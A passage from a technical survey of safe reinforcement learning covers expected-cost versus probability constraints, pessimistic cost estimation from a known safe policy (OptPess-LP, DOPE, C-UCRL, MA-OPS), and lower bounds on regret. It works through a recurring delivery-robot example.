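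Penalties can work well once tuned. In a simulated squatting task for a humanoid robot, Mestres and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty weight gave about the same safety and performance as their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

### From expected cost to a safe trajectory

With a suitable cost, an expected-cost limit does bound the probability of an unsafe episode. Label every state safe or unsafe, and take an episode with states s_0, …, s_T, which makes T + 1 states. To keep the whole episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ, charge

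- 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe state, and
- −δ/(T+1) for each safe state,

and require the expected total to be at most zero. Every state contributes −δ/(T+1), which adds up to −δ, and each unsafe state adds a further 1. The total is therefore N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe states, and the constraint says that E[N] ≤ δ. An episode is unsafe exactly when N is at least 1, so Markov's inequality with a = 1 gives

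P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ.

Paternain and colleagues proved this result using the average fraction of time spent in safe states, which must be at least 1 − δ/(T+1). Markov's inequality is informative here because a single unsafe state lowers a trajectory's fraction by 1/(T+1), which is 20 times the allowed average shortfall of δ/(T+1) when δ = 0.05.

In an episode of 100 states with δ = 0.05, each unsafe state adds 0.9995 to the score and each safe state subtracts 0.0005. An entirely safe episode scores −0.05 and an episode with one unsafe state scores 0.95, so 19 safe episodes offset one episode with a single unsafe state. Requiring the agent to spend 95% of its time in safe states is not enough either, because an agent with exactly five unsafe states in every episode would meet that requirement and never have a safe episode.

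This conversion is practical because the cost is still a sum over time steps, so existing CMDP algorithms can handle it. It also applies to large or continuous state spaces, because the argument uses only the probabilities of events and doesn't need a finite model. But the conversion applies only to a policy that actually satisfies the constraint, and a learner has to establish from data that its policy does.

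### Why the conversion is conservative

The bound is exact if an episode can contain at most one unsafe state, for example because a collision ends the trip. Otherwise the constraint can count the same accident repeatedly. If a robot that leaves the safe area always stays outside for 20 steps, E[N] is 20 times the probability of leaving. With δ = 0.05, the constraint then limits that probability to 0.0025, although 0.05 would have been acceptable.

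An unsafe episode can be unsafe in all T + 1 states, so Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ/(T+1) to prove that the converted problem has a solution. In the example with 100 states, this means some policy must fail in at most one episode in 2,000, even though the designer would accept one in 20.

To avoid the repeated counting, a designer can add a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and count only the first violation in each episode. The expected count per episode then equals the probability that the episode is unsafe. However, the agent has no incentive to return to safety after a violation, because further unsafe steps are not counted.

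Discounting causes a different problem. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so unsafe states late in the episode count for less. Mestres and colleagues show that the charges above then guarantee only that the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

For 100 states and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7, so a nominal bound of 5% becomes 8.6%. For 500 states, κ is about 30 and the bound exceeds 100%. Dividing δ by κ in the charges restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint correspondingly stricter. Training nevertheless used γ below 1 because it worked better in practice.

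For tasks with no fixed end, Paternain and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only up to a time T_0 that the designer chooses. The guarantee requires the discounted fraction of time in unsafe states to be at most δ(1 − γ)γ^(T_0). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.0002 for 100 steps and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for 1,000.

Even an exact conversion only bounds the event-level probability by δ, so if δ is fixed, the probability can remain at δ. To make it tend to zero, the designer has to lower δ during training, which also lowers the reward. For the delivery robot, δ = 0.01 allows driving fast in 5% of episodes, for a reward of 0.43.

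### Constraining the probability directly

Chen and colleagues avoid the conversion and require directly that the whole trajectory be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If the set of policies is rich enough to contain every possible policy, the best reward under this constraint is at least as high as under the converted one, and higher by at most

λ̂ · δT/(T+1),

where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier in the converted problem. For λ̂ = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100 states, the conversion costs at most 0.495 in reward. The bound tightens as δ shrinks unless the multiplier grows to compensate, which can happen if safety is hard to achieve.

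Learning is harder when the constraint is on the probability of a safe trajectory. Policy-gradient algorithms estimate how a small change in the policy would affect an objective. When the objective is a sum of costs, they can evaluate each action by the costs that follow it. The probability of a safe trajectory is the expected value of a product, which is 1 if every state is safe and 0 otherwise. In the simplest estimate by Chen and colleagues, an episode with a single unsafe state therefore contributes nothing to the safety gradient. Their improved version estimates the probability of remaining safe from each point onward, so the safe part of a failed episode still provides information.

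They combine these gradients with a primal-dual method and prove three convergence results, none of which guarantees the safety of the policy currently in use:

- The best multiplier found so far approaches the optimum, up to an error that depends on the step size and the accuracy of the policy updates.
- The expected reward, averaged over iterations, is eventually at least the optimum minus a similar error.
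- The probability of a safe trajectory, averaged over iterations, is eventually at least 1 − δ.

A learner that alternates between policies with safety probabilities of 1 and 0.9 satisfies the last statement for δ = 0.05, although every second policy fails twice as often as allowed. All three results assume that the learner nearly solves the penalised problem after each change in the multiplier, but in the experiments the learner made only one policy update each time.

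The direct constraint was safer in those experiments. On a simulated lunar lander with a speed limit and a target of 95% safe episodes, Chen and colleagues measured 84.3% with no constraint and 89.0% with the cumulative constraint. With the direct constraint, their simpler gradient estimate reached 93.3% and the improved one 95.3%. A policy that met the converted constraint would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the 89.0% result does not contradict the theorem, but it does show that training may not produce a policy that meets that constraint.

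Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that gradient estimates for the direct constraint vary so much over long episodes that learning sometimes fails altogether. Mestres and colleagues also found that the direct constraint tended to stall learning, and they used a smoothed version of the cumulative charge in their robot experiments.

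As a compromise, Chen and Paternain count windows of consecutive states that are entirely safe. Windows of length one give the cumulative constraint, and a single window covering the whole episode gives the direct one. With 100 states and windows of ten, there are 91 windows, and the expected number of safe ones must be at least 91 − δ. The same union-bound argument, that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, proves that meeting this requirement is enough to satisfy the direct constraint for every window length. The requirement can be stricter than either extreme, because one isolated unsafe state in the middle of the episode makes ten windows unsafe. Even so, Chen and Paternain report a better balance of reward and safety than with either extreme in simulated tasks with a ball and a car.

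For finite models, the amount of data may be less of an obstacle than computation. Expected-cost problems with known transitions are linear programs, whereas probability constraints generally produce non-convex problems. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add the remaining cost budget to the state and work backwards to bound the probability of exceeding it. At each step they assume the worst transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. The same data can then certify any number of policies. Up to constants and logarithms, their method needs

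SA · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the tolerated loss of reward and ρ is a margin in the violation probability. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the reward term is four million samples per state and action and the safety term one million, so certifying the probability is the smaller part of the work.

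The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that the learner has a solver for the non-convex planning problem, with no limit on the solver's running time. The learner also samples freely from a simulator, so the guarantee applies only to the policy it returns, not to safety during training.

### When an expected-cost limit is the right one

Some costs add up across episodes, so a low-cost episode offsets a high-cost one. Energy bills, operating budgets and gradual wear often work this way. Suppose the costs in the table are units of electricity, the robot makes 1,000 independent trips a month, and its owner budgets 25,000 units. The policy that costs 26 on 96% of trips uses about 24,960 units a month, with a standard deviation of about 160. The policy that costs 250 on 10% of trips uses about 25,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,400.

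The first policy is better for the owner, and it does not matter that nearly every trip uses slightly more than 25 units. A rule that at most 10% of trips may exceed 25 units would reject the first policy and accept the other. A probability constraint like this ignores the size of an overrun, so it would also accept a policy that used 25,000 units on one trip in ten.

Stricter constraints can also sacrifice reward for no benefit. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example with a cost threshold of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy chooses each of two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. Some of its paths exceed the threshold, so requiring every path to stay within it would exclude this policy. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward, and say the choice depends on the needs of the application.

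If both the frequency and the size of overruns matter, a designer can limit the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. This average is 26 for the first electricity policy and 250 for the second, so a limit of 25 rejects both. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums would want this measure, whereas a maker of self-driving cars needs to limit the probability of an accident.

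The same physical quantity can require different constraints. If the robot has a battery that holds only 25 units and cannot recharge on the way, the policy that was best for the electricity bill leaves the robot stranded on 96% of its trips.

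## Starting from a known safe policy: cautious cost estimates

The learner has to estimate the constrained cost from data it collects while the limit already applies. If it knows one safe policy, it can start there and move towards riskier behaviour only while its highest plausible estimate of the cost stays within the limit. This approach gives the simplest proof that the probability of a policy-level violation tends to zero.

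### A proof for the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot knows that driving slow never causes a collision, that a trip contains at most one collision, and what both actions earn. It does not know the collision rate c of driving fast. Before episode k it has made n fast trips, and the share of them that ended in a collision is its estimate ĉ. It adds an allowance

m = √(1.5 ln k / n)

and drives fast with probability

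f = 0.1 / min(1, ĉ + m),

or always, if this number is above 1. Before its first fast trip, it uses f = 0.1.

The expected number of collisions in episode k is f·c. If ĉ + m is at least c, this is at most 0.1. The policy can therefore violate the limit only if the estimate is too low by more than m. For a fixed n, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such an error by

exp(−2nm²) = exp(−3 ln k) = 1/k³.

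But n is not fixed, because the robot's earlier results affect how often it drives fast. To get round this, imagine a list, written in advance, of the outcomes of all the fast trips the robot could ever make. Each time it drives fast, it reads the next entry. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first entry, to the first two entries, and so on. Before episode k the robot has read fewer than k entries, so n has fewer than k possible values, and a union bound over them gives

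p_k ≤ k · 1/k³ = 1/k².

The violation probability therefore tends to zero. The bounds also have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the violations stop with probability one.

The robot's reward also improves. Since f never falls below 0.1, the robot keeps making fast trips, so m shrinks to zero and the policy approaches the half-and-half policy from the safe side. The table assumes that the estimate is exactly 0.2 once there are data.

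| Episode | Fast trips so far | Allowance m | Probability of fast | Expected collisions | Expected reward | Bound on p_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.204 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.55 | one in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 480,000 | 0.0066 | 0.48 | 0.097 | 0.69 | one in a trillion |

A robot that starts without data approaches the optimal policy a little more slowly. If its estimate stays near 0.2, it makes about 170 fast trips in the first 1,000 episodes and about 471,000 in the first million. Its regret after a million episodes is then about 17,000, compared with 300,000 for a robot that always goes slow.

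The bound 1/k² holds for every possible collision rate, but it can be very loose for a particular rate. With 250 fast trips in episode 1,000, the allowance is above 0.2. If the true rate is 0.2, the robot could not violate the limit even if it had seen no collisions. At this rate, a violation requires more than 37.5 ln k fast trips, so none can happen before episode 200. The bounds from episode 200 onward add up to 0.005, so the robot has at least a 99.5% chance of never violating the limit.

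The robot does not know the rate, so it cannot rely on that figure. It can keep the chance of ever violating the limit below a chosen δ, whatever the rate, by replacing 3 ln k in the calculation with 3 ln k + ln(π²/(6δ)). For δ = 0.01, this makes the allowance about 12% wider in episode 1,000.

### What the proof assumes

The argument is short, but it uses four assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

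- Every cost lies between 0 and 1. If a fast trip could cause three collisions, driving fast 10% of the time could already mean 0.3 expected collisions, and Hoeffding's inequality would require an allowance three times as wide.
- Fast trips are independent and their collision rate never changes. Suppose it doubles to 0.4 after a million episodes. Expected collisions jump to 0.19, and the old data then hold the estimate down for so long that the policy stays above the limit, by ever smaller amounts, for more than a billion further episodes.
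- The robot records its collisions correctly. If a sensor misses a quarter of them, the estimate tends to 0.15 and the policy ends up above the limit, as in the earlier example of a 15% estimate. More data make this worse, because the allowance that might have covered the error shrinks. The violation probability then tends to one.
- Slow is safe, and the robot knows its cost. If slow trips actually caused a collision 5% of the time, the half-and-half policy would cause 0.125 expected collisions, and the robot should drive fast only a third of the time.

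The proof also depends on the limit applying to the policy's average cost. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study problems without changing states, like this one. They point out that the problem has no solution if the actions are unrelated and every action taken must have an expected cost below the threshold. Slow trips give no information about the cost of fast ones, so the first fast trip may already be a violation. Mixing the two actions avoids this, because a 10% chance of driving fast keeps the average cost within the limit even in the worst case.

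The stricter requirement becomes feasible if the actions are related. If a robot can choose any speed and knows that collisions rise in proportion to speed, it can try a speed slightly above the known safe one and use the result to estimate how many collisions a much higher speed would cause. The linear algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues makes the same kind of inference. It needs every action on the straight line between the safe action and any other action to be available.

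### Optimism about reward

In the delivery robot example, the reward for each action was known. A learner that also has to estimate rewards can get stuck if it is cautious about rewards as well as costs. Suppose heavy traffic delays the robot's first few fast trips, so that they earn only 0.3 on average. If the robot relies on this estimate, it goes back to driving slowly, which earns 0.4, and never learns that fast trips usually earn 1.

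Reinforcement learning algorithms usually explore by being optimistic about reward. They add an allowance to their reward estimates, so that rarely tried actions look better than the data suggest. Trying such an action either confirms the high estimate or lowers it. Safe exploration combines this optimism with pessimism about cost. Zheng and Ratliff used the combination for CMDPs with known transition probabilities, and Pacchiano and colleagues developed it for problems without changing states. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended it to CMDPs with unknown transition probabilities.

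The constraint makes the optimism harder to get right. Without a constraint, the learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward, which is at least the true reward of the best policy. Its regret is then at most the amount by which it overestimated its own policy's reward, which shrinks with more data. But under a pessimistic cost limit, the best permitted policy may look unsafe, so the learner cannot choose it.

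The proofs deal with this by mixing the best permitted policy with the safe one until the mixture passes the pessimistic test. The mixture earns less, and the reward allowance has to be large enough to make up the difference. In the linear algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, the reward allowance is

1 + 2(1 − r_0)/ξ

times the basic width of the confidence interval, where r_0 is the reward of the safe action and ξ its slack. The cost allowance is just the basic width. For the delivery robot's numbers, r_0 = 0.4 and ξ = 0.1, the factor is 13.

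### OptPess-LP, step by step

Liu, Zhou and colleagues call their algorithm OptPess-LP, for optimism, pessimism and linear programming. Its inputs are the number of episodes K, the failure probability δ, the threshold d, a strictly safe policy π_0 and that policy's expected cost c_0. The slack is ξ = d − c_0, written τ − c⁰ in their paper. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every state, action and step, it counts its past visits N and computes the average reward, the average cost and the frequency of each next state. The basic allowance is β = √(Z/N), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
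2. It raises each cost estimate by (1 + SH)β.
3. It computes the expected cost of π_0 using the raised costs and the estimated transitions. If the result is at least (d + c_0)/2, halfway between the safe policy's true cost and the threshold, it runs π_0 in this episode.
4. Otherwise it raises each reward estimate by αβ, where α = 1 + SH + 4H(1 + SH)/ξ.
5. It solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most d, and runs that policy for one episode.

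The linear program has roughly SAH variables and constraints, so with ten states, ten actions and ten steps it has about a thousand and is easy to solve. Step 3 is necessary because the allowances are so large at the start that even π_0 looks unsafe, and there may be no policy that passes the test in step 5. Running π_0 reduces the allowances for the states and actions it visits. Once the pessimistic cost of π_0 is below the halfway point, policies close to π_0 also pass, and the learner can start to explore.

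The factor 1 + SH in step 2 allows β for error in the estimated cost and SHβ for error in the estimated transitions. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, explain that the second allowance is needed because a policy can break the limit even if the learner overestimates the cost of every state and action, since it may underestimate the chance of reaching the costly ones. Suppose a shortcut leads to a crowded yard with probability 0.3, and the yard costs 1 at each of the next five steps. A robot that has ended up there in only 10% of its attempts will expect a cost of 0.5 instead of 1.5, even if it knows exactly what the yard costs. OptPess-LP allows for each of the S transition probabilities to be wrong by β and for each such error to raise the later cost by as much as Hβ, which gives SHβ in total.

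The safety proof compares a policy's pessimistic cost with its true cost, one step at a time. If all the confidence intervals hold, the raised cost at each step exceeds the true cost by at least SHβ, and the transition error lowers the estimate by at most SHβ. The difference at each step is therefore never negative, so a policy's pessimistic cost is never below its true cost. This holds for every policy at once, so the learner can choose its policy using the same data. The intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, by a union bound over a list, fixed in advance, of all states, actions, steps and visit counts.

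The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in all K episodes has an expected cost of at most d, and that regret is at most

H³√(S³AK)/ξ + H⁵S³A/min(ξ, ξ²),

up to constants and logarithms. The second term includes the initial phase, in which the learner runs π_0 for up to about H⁴S³A/min(ξ, ξ²) episodes and may lose up to H in each.

This phase can last longer than any realistic training run. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps per episode, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, Z is about 30 and 1 + SH is 101. Even if the safe policy followed the same path every time, the allowance after a million episodes would still be 0.56 per step, or 5.6 per episode. The learner leaves the initial phase only when the allowance is below about half the slack. The slack is at most 10, the maximum cost of an episode, so the allowance would have to be below about 5. OptPess-LP would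 therefore run the safe policy in all million episodes, whatever the threshold. With a slack of 1, it would need about 140 million episodes before it tried anything new.

### What the slack pays for

The slack ξ affects the length of the initial phase, the reward allowance and the regret bound. It matters for reward because of the mixing argument. If the learner overestimates the cost of the best permitted policy by e, a mixture that runs this policy with probability

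ξ / (ξ + 2e)

and π_0 otherwise is sure to pass the pessimistic test after the initial phase. For e = 0.5, this probability is 0.5 with a slack of 1, but only 0.09 with a slack of 0.1. The reward allowance has to compensate. With ten states and ten steps, its factor α is 4,141 for a slack of 1 and 40,501 for a slack of 0.1, while the factor for costs is 101 in both cases.

Some of this added regret is unavoidable. For linear problems with a limit on every action, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that any algorithm that runs long enough has a regret of at least (1 − r_0)/(21ξ²) on some problem. For r_0 = 0.4, this bound is about 3 when ξ = 0.1 but about 29,000 when ξ = 0.001. The upper bounds are worse because they also contain √K multiplied by 1/ξ. Kitamura and colleagues list eight algorithms with this factor, including their own, and say it is an open question whether a better method could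 avoid it.

### C-UCRL: when the transitions are known

The learner needs no allowance for transitions if it already knows how its actions move it between states. Zheng and Ratliff give the example of a Mars rover that can predict its own movements but does not know which ground is hazardous. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, limits the long-run average cost per step instead of the total cost of an episode.

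Episode k of C-UCRL lasts kh steps, where h is a fixed number. The learner runs the safe baseline policy for the first h steps, updates its estimates, and solves a linear program with raised rewards and costs. It runs the resulting policy for the remaining (k − 1)h steps, so the baseline takes up 10% of episode 10 and 1% of episode 100. The safety proof is as short as the one for the delivery robot, because the learner knows exactly how often each policy visits each state. The new policy is therefore safe as long as the raised costs are at least the true ones.

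C-UCRL makes a stronger assumption about its safe policy than OptPess-LP does. Its regret proof requires the policy to visit every state and take every action there with positive probability. A policy that always drives slowly would not qualify, but one that drives fast 10% of the time would.

The regret bound is of order T^(3/4) over T steps, up to logarithms. For T = 1,000,000 this is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The bound grows faster than √T because the proof uses only the data from the baseline steps. By episode k there are about kh of these, so the estimation error is of order 1/√k. The episode has kh steps, so its loss is of order √k for fixed h. Over K episodes the loss adds up to order K^(3/2), which is T^(3/4) because T grows like K². The algorithm also uses the data from its other steps, so it may learn better than the bound suggests.

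Zheng and Ratliff also tested a two-action problem similar to the slow and fast example. The action that earned more also cost more, so the best permitted policy chose it 75% of the time. Starting from a baseline that chose each action half the time, C-UCRL moved towards this policy, and the average share of the costlier action never went above 75%.

### DOPE: getting off the safe policy sooner

The OptPess-LP paper contains no experiments. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm in *DOPE* and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, as the calculation above suggests. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a further kind of optimism by choosing a policy and a transition model together, and it may pick the most favourable model consistent with the data.

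DOPE stays safe even though the learner now also judges the cost of its policy in a model it picked for being favourable, because the raised costs include an allowance for the difference between that model and the true one. If the confidence intervals hold, a policy's cost in the true model exceeds its cost in the chosen model by no more than this allowance. The allowance is smaller for transitions that almost always or almost never happen, because they vary less.

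DOPE runs the safe policy for a precomputed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/ξ², and then never returns to it. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it runs is safe. Its regret bound is of order H³S√(AK)/ξ, which is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S, or ten for a problem with a hundred states.

In an experiment by Bura and colleagues, a controller streamed media to a device and chose between a fast and a slow wireless service at each of ten steps. It had to keep a buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The known safe policy was the best one under a stricter limit of one use per episode on average. Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE's regret began to level off, while that of OptPess-LP was still growing linearly. Neither algorithm violated the limit. An algorithm that did not estimate costs pessimistically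 learned fastest but violated the limit substantially.

DOPE's regret was somewhat lower when it started from a less cautious safe policy, even though such a policy has less slack and the regret bound gets worse as slack shrinks. The delivery robot example suggests a reason. Always driving slow earns 0.3 less than the best permitted policy and has a slack of 0.1. Driving fast a quarter of the time earns 0.15 less and has a slack of 0.05. The ratio of lost reward to slack is 3 in both cases. In the mixing argument of Pacchiano and colleagues, this ratio determines how large the reward allowance must be, so a safe policy with less slack doesn't need a larger allowance if it earns correspondingly more.

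Yu and colleagues found a small gap in DOPE's analysis. The proof requires an allowance that never grows as data come in, but DOPE's can. A slightly larger allowance fixes this. They also propose DOPE+, which tracks how much the later cost varies instead of assuming it can always be as high as H. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of √H. If the slack is proportional to the episode length, the new bound is within a factor of about √S of the best any algorithm can guarantee.

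That improvement applies to very long runs. DOPE+ replaces a factor of 2H in the allowance with 8√H, which is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps, and it adds further terms. In the example with ten states, ten actions and ten steps, one of the added terms is still above 60,000 after a million visits, although the cost at a step is at most 1. With the constants in the theorem, DOPE+ would have to stay on the safe policy far longer than OptPess-LP would.

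All these theorems are for finite models, and the DOPE experiments described here used models with 3 and 21 states. Kitamura and colleagues extend the approach to models with very many states, if rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a known list of D features. Their algorithm runs the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is still uncertain. In the simplest version of the problem, the number of these runs grows only logarithmically with K. The computing time does not depend on the number of states, but the regret bound is large. Its leading term, √(D⁵H⁸K)/ξ, is about 3 million times √K with ten features, ten steps and a slack of 1.

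The same approach also works for several goals. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that explores under pessimistic cost estimates without being given weights for the goals. It can later compute a safe policy for any weighting without collecting more data.

### From a fixed δ to a vanishing probability

These theorems limit each policy's expected cost, so accidents can still happen. The delivery robot following the rule at the start of this section has about 94,000 collisions in its first million episodes, even though it may well never have violated its limit.

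For OptPess-LP and DOPE, the failure probability is also fixed, so the bound on p_k does not shrink. The 1/k² confidence schedule described earlier can make it shrink, because the safety proof for episode k uses only that episode's confidence intervals.

In OptPess-LP, replace Z with

Z_k = ln(4S²AHk³/δ).

Each interval then fails with probability at most 2exp(−Z_k). In episode k there are at most SAHk intervals for costs, counting every possible number of visits, and S²AHk for transitions. Adding up their failure probabilities gives

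p_k ≤ 4S²AHk · exp(−Z_k) = δ/k².

With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and δ = 0.01, the allowance in episode one million is about 37% wider than in the original algorithm with K set to a million. Safety no longer depends on knowing K in advance. The published regret bound does not cover this variant, although the change should affect only logarithmic factors. C-UCRL does not need this change because its intervals already widen with time in this way.

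## What the learner must know in advance

The proofs in the previous section assume that the learner already knows a safe policy. Without such knowledge, no learner can be guaranteed to stay within the limit from the first episode.

Suppose the delivery robot has two driving modes, A and B, and knows only that a trip contains at most one collision. Any policy it starts with chooses one of the modes with probability at least one half. In one possible world, A always ends in a collision and B never does. In another, the reverse is true. The first policy causes at least 0.5 expected collisions in at least one of these worlds, which is at least five times the limit, although both worlds contain a strictly safe policy. Drawing the first policy at random does not help, because in one of the worlds it is still unsafe with probability at least one half. A better algorithm cannot help either, because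 the robot has no data yet.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that a learner with no prior knowledge cannot achieve both sublinear regret and a high probability of safety in every episode, even in problems where the state never changes.

### Safe sets that cannot grow

Knowing a safe action in advance may still not be enough. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies problems where the state doesn't change and every action must be safe. The learner starts with a list of candidate constraints, one of which is true, and gets a noisy measurement of the constraint after each action. It discards candidates that fit the data badly and plays only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones.

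This set of certainly safe actions may stop growing. This happens when the learner knows the exact cost of every action in the set, but for each action outside it, some remaining candidate makes that action unsafe. Actions in the set produce the same data whether or not that candidate is true, so a learner that must be safe in either case can never leave the set. If the best action in the set earns c less per round than the best safe action overall, regret after K rounds is at least cK.

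For example, suppose the delivery robot must choose one mode for each trip, and that mode's collision probability must not exceed 0.1. The robot knows that slow mode is safe, but it does not know that fast mode is also permitted, with collisions on only 5% of trips. Slow trips reveal nothing about fast ones, so the robot keeps choosing slow and loses 0.6 in reward on every trip, or 600,000 over a million trips. For finite sets of actions, Sridharan and Yoo rule out such cases by assuming that any two candidates differ by at least a fixed amount on some action known to be safe.

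In their other example, each action is a list of numbers, such as motor settings, and its cost is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The cost limit is zero, and the only action known to be safe is doing nothing, which means setting every number to zero. Its cost is zero whatever the weights are, so the learner finds out nothing about them and has to repeat the same action forever.

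If the limit b is positive, doing nothing satisfies the constraint with slack b. If the weights are also bounded, all sufficiently small actions are safe. The learner can then scale down promising actions until they are certain to be safe and learn from those, much as the robot in the previous section tries slightly higher speeds. For linear rewards, Sridharan and Yoo prove a regret bound of order D√K/b, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the number of settings.

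### The price of avoiding violations

A learner that tolerates some violations can escape from such a set by trying actions that are only possibly safe. Stradi and colleagues prove how much reward it must give up if it wants to keep the total violation small. Their theorem compares two problems with one state, a cost limit of 0.5 and two actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost in problem 1 | Cost in problem 2 |
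|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0 | 0.5 − ξ | 0.5 − ξ |

The bold action slightly violates the constraint in problem 1 and just satisfies it in problem 2. Total violation counts only positive excesses over the constraint's limit. If a learner's total violation in problem 1 grows more slowly than √K with high probability, then its regret in problem 2 is at least of order √K/ξ with probability close to 3/4.

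In problem 1, a policy is safe only if it chooses the careful action with probability at least ε/(ε + ξ), so a learner with little violation must choose it about that often. The proof sets ε to a small multiple of 1/√K, which makes the two problems so similar that K observations cannot reliably distinguish them. A learner that is cautious in problem 1 will therefore probably be equally cautious in problem 2, where caution is unnecessary and each careful action loses 0.5.

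Over a million episodes, ε = 1/(4√K) is 0.00025. With a slack of 0.1, a learner that never violates the limit in problem 1 must choose the careful action in about 0.25% of episodes. In problem 2 it then loses about 1,250 in reward. With a slack of 0.01, the share rises to 2.4% and the loss to about 12,200. The rewards are fixed and easy to learn, so almost all of this regret comes from the cost limit.

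The theorem does not cover learners whose violation grows as fast as √K. Stradi and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs policies as long as they might be safe. Its regret and total violation are both of order √K, and neither bound depends on the slack.

### Closing the gap

For learners that must be safe in every episode, this lower bound left a gap to the regret bound of the algorithm that Stradi and colleagues proposed. The lower bound depends on ξ_max, the largest slack that any policy attains. The algorithm's regret bound depends instead on ξ_0, the slack of the known safe policy, and is of order √K/ξ_0² when ξ_0 is below 1. A robot that knows only that driving fast 45% of the time is safe has a ξ_0 of 0.01, although always driving slow would give it a slack of 0.1.

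In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi closed the gap, up to logarithms, in its dependence on K and the two slacks. They first showed that the existing algorithm's regret is of order √K/ξ_0. They then designed a new one, MA-OPS, which uses the known policy to search for a safer one:

1. It finds the policy with the largest slack under the most favourable costs and transitions consistent with the data. This slack is an upper estimate of ξ_max.
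2. It computes the same policy's slack under the least favourable costs and transitions.
3. If this lower figure is at least half the upper estimate, the policy becomes the new baseline. The search also ends if the original policy's slack is already that large.
4. Otherwise the learner mixes the new policy with the original one, so that the mixture is certainly safe, and collects more data.

With high probability every policy is safe, including those used during the search, and regret is of order

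√K/ξ_max + 1/(ξ_0 ξ_max).

With K = 1,000,000, ξ_0 = 0.01 and ξ_max = 0.1, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √K/ξ_0. These figures omit factors that depend on the size of the problem. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, the bound on the search length alone is ten million times 1/(ξ_0 ξ_max), up to logarithms.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term. They consider two profitable actions. One has slack ξ_max and the other is unsafe, but the learner does not know which. A policy that is safe in either case can give the two actions a total probability of only about ξ_0/ξ_max. Each trial of one of them provides information of order ξ_max², so an episode provides about ξ_0 ξ_max on average. The learner therefore needs about 1/(ξ_0 ξ_max) episodes to tell the actions apart, and it loses reward in most of them.

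### Learning a safe policy from scratch

If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it can look for one first and then explore cautiously. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* develops this approach for problems with several goals, such as fast delivery and low energy use. It starts with CSTRL, an algorithm that is given a safe policy and its cost.

The user gives each goal a weight. For each goal, CSTRL measures how far a policy falls short of the best value any safe policy can achieve. It then minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. With suitable positive weights, it can find every safe policy that cannot be improved on one goal without becoming unsafe or doing worse on another. The learner does not know the best values in advance, so each round of training includes one trip for the main policy and one for each goal, and all of these trips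 must be safe.

After each round, CSTRL moves its policies towards higher optimistic reward, keeping to policies that might be safe. It then computes the highest plausible cost w of each new policy. If w is above the threshold d, it runs the known safe policy, with cost c_0, with probability

(w − d) / (w − c_0),

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most d. For the delivery robot before its first fast trip, w = 1, d = 0.1 and c_0 = 0, so it drives slow with probability 0.9, as in the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that CSTRL runs is safe, and so is the single policy that it returns.

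The returned policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√K after K rounds, but the factor multiplying 1/√K is large. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and a slack of 1, the leading term is 10⁷/√K, up to constants and logarithms. Policies can differ by at most 10 on the shortfall measure, so the bound gives no information until about a trillion rounds.

If the learner knows which policy is safe but not its cost, it first runs that policy until the average observed cost is clearly below the threshold. For a delivery robot whose safe policy is to always go slow, with δ = 0.01 and a planned run of a million trips, this takes about 8,900 trips. None of them violates the threshold, but each earns 0.3 less reward than the best permitted policy would.

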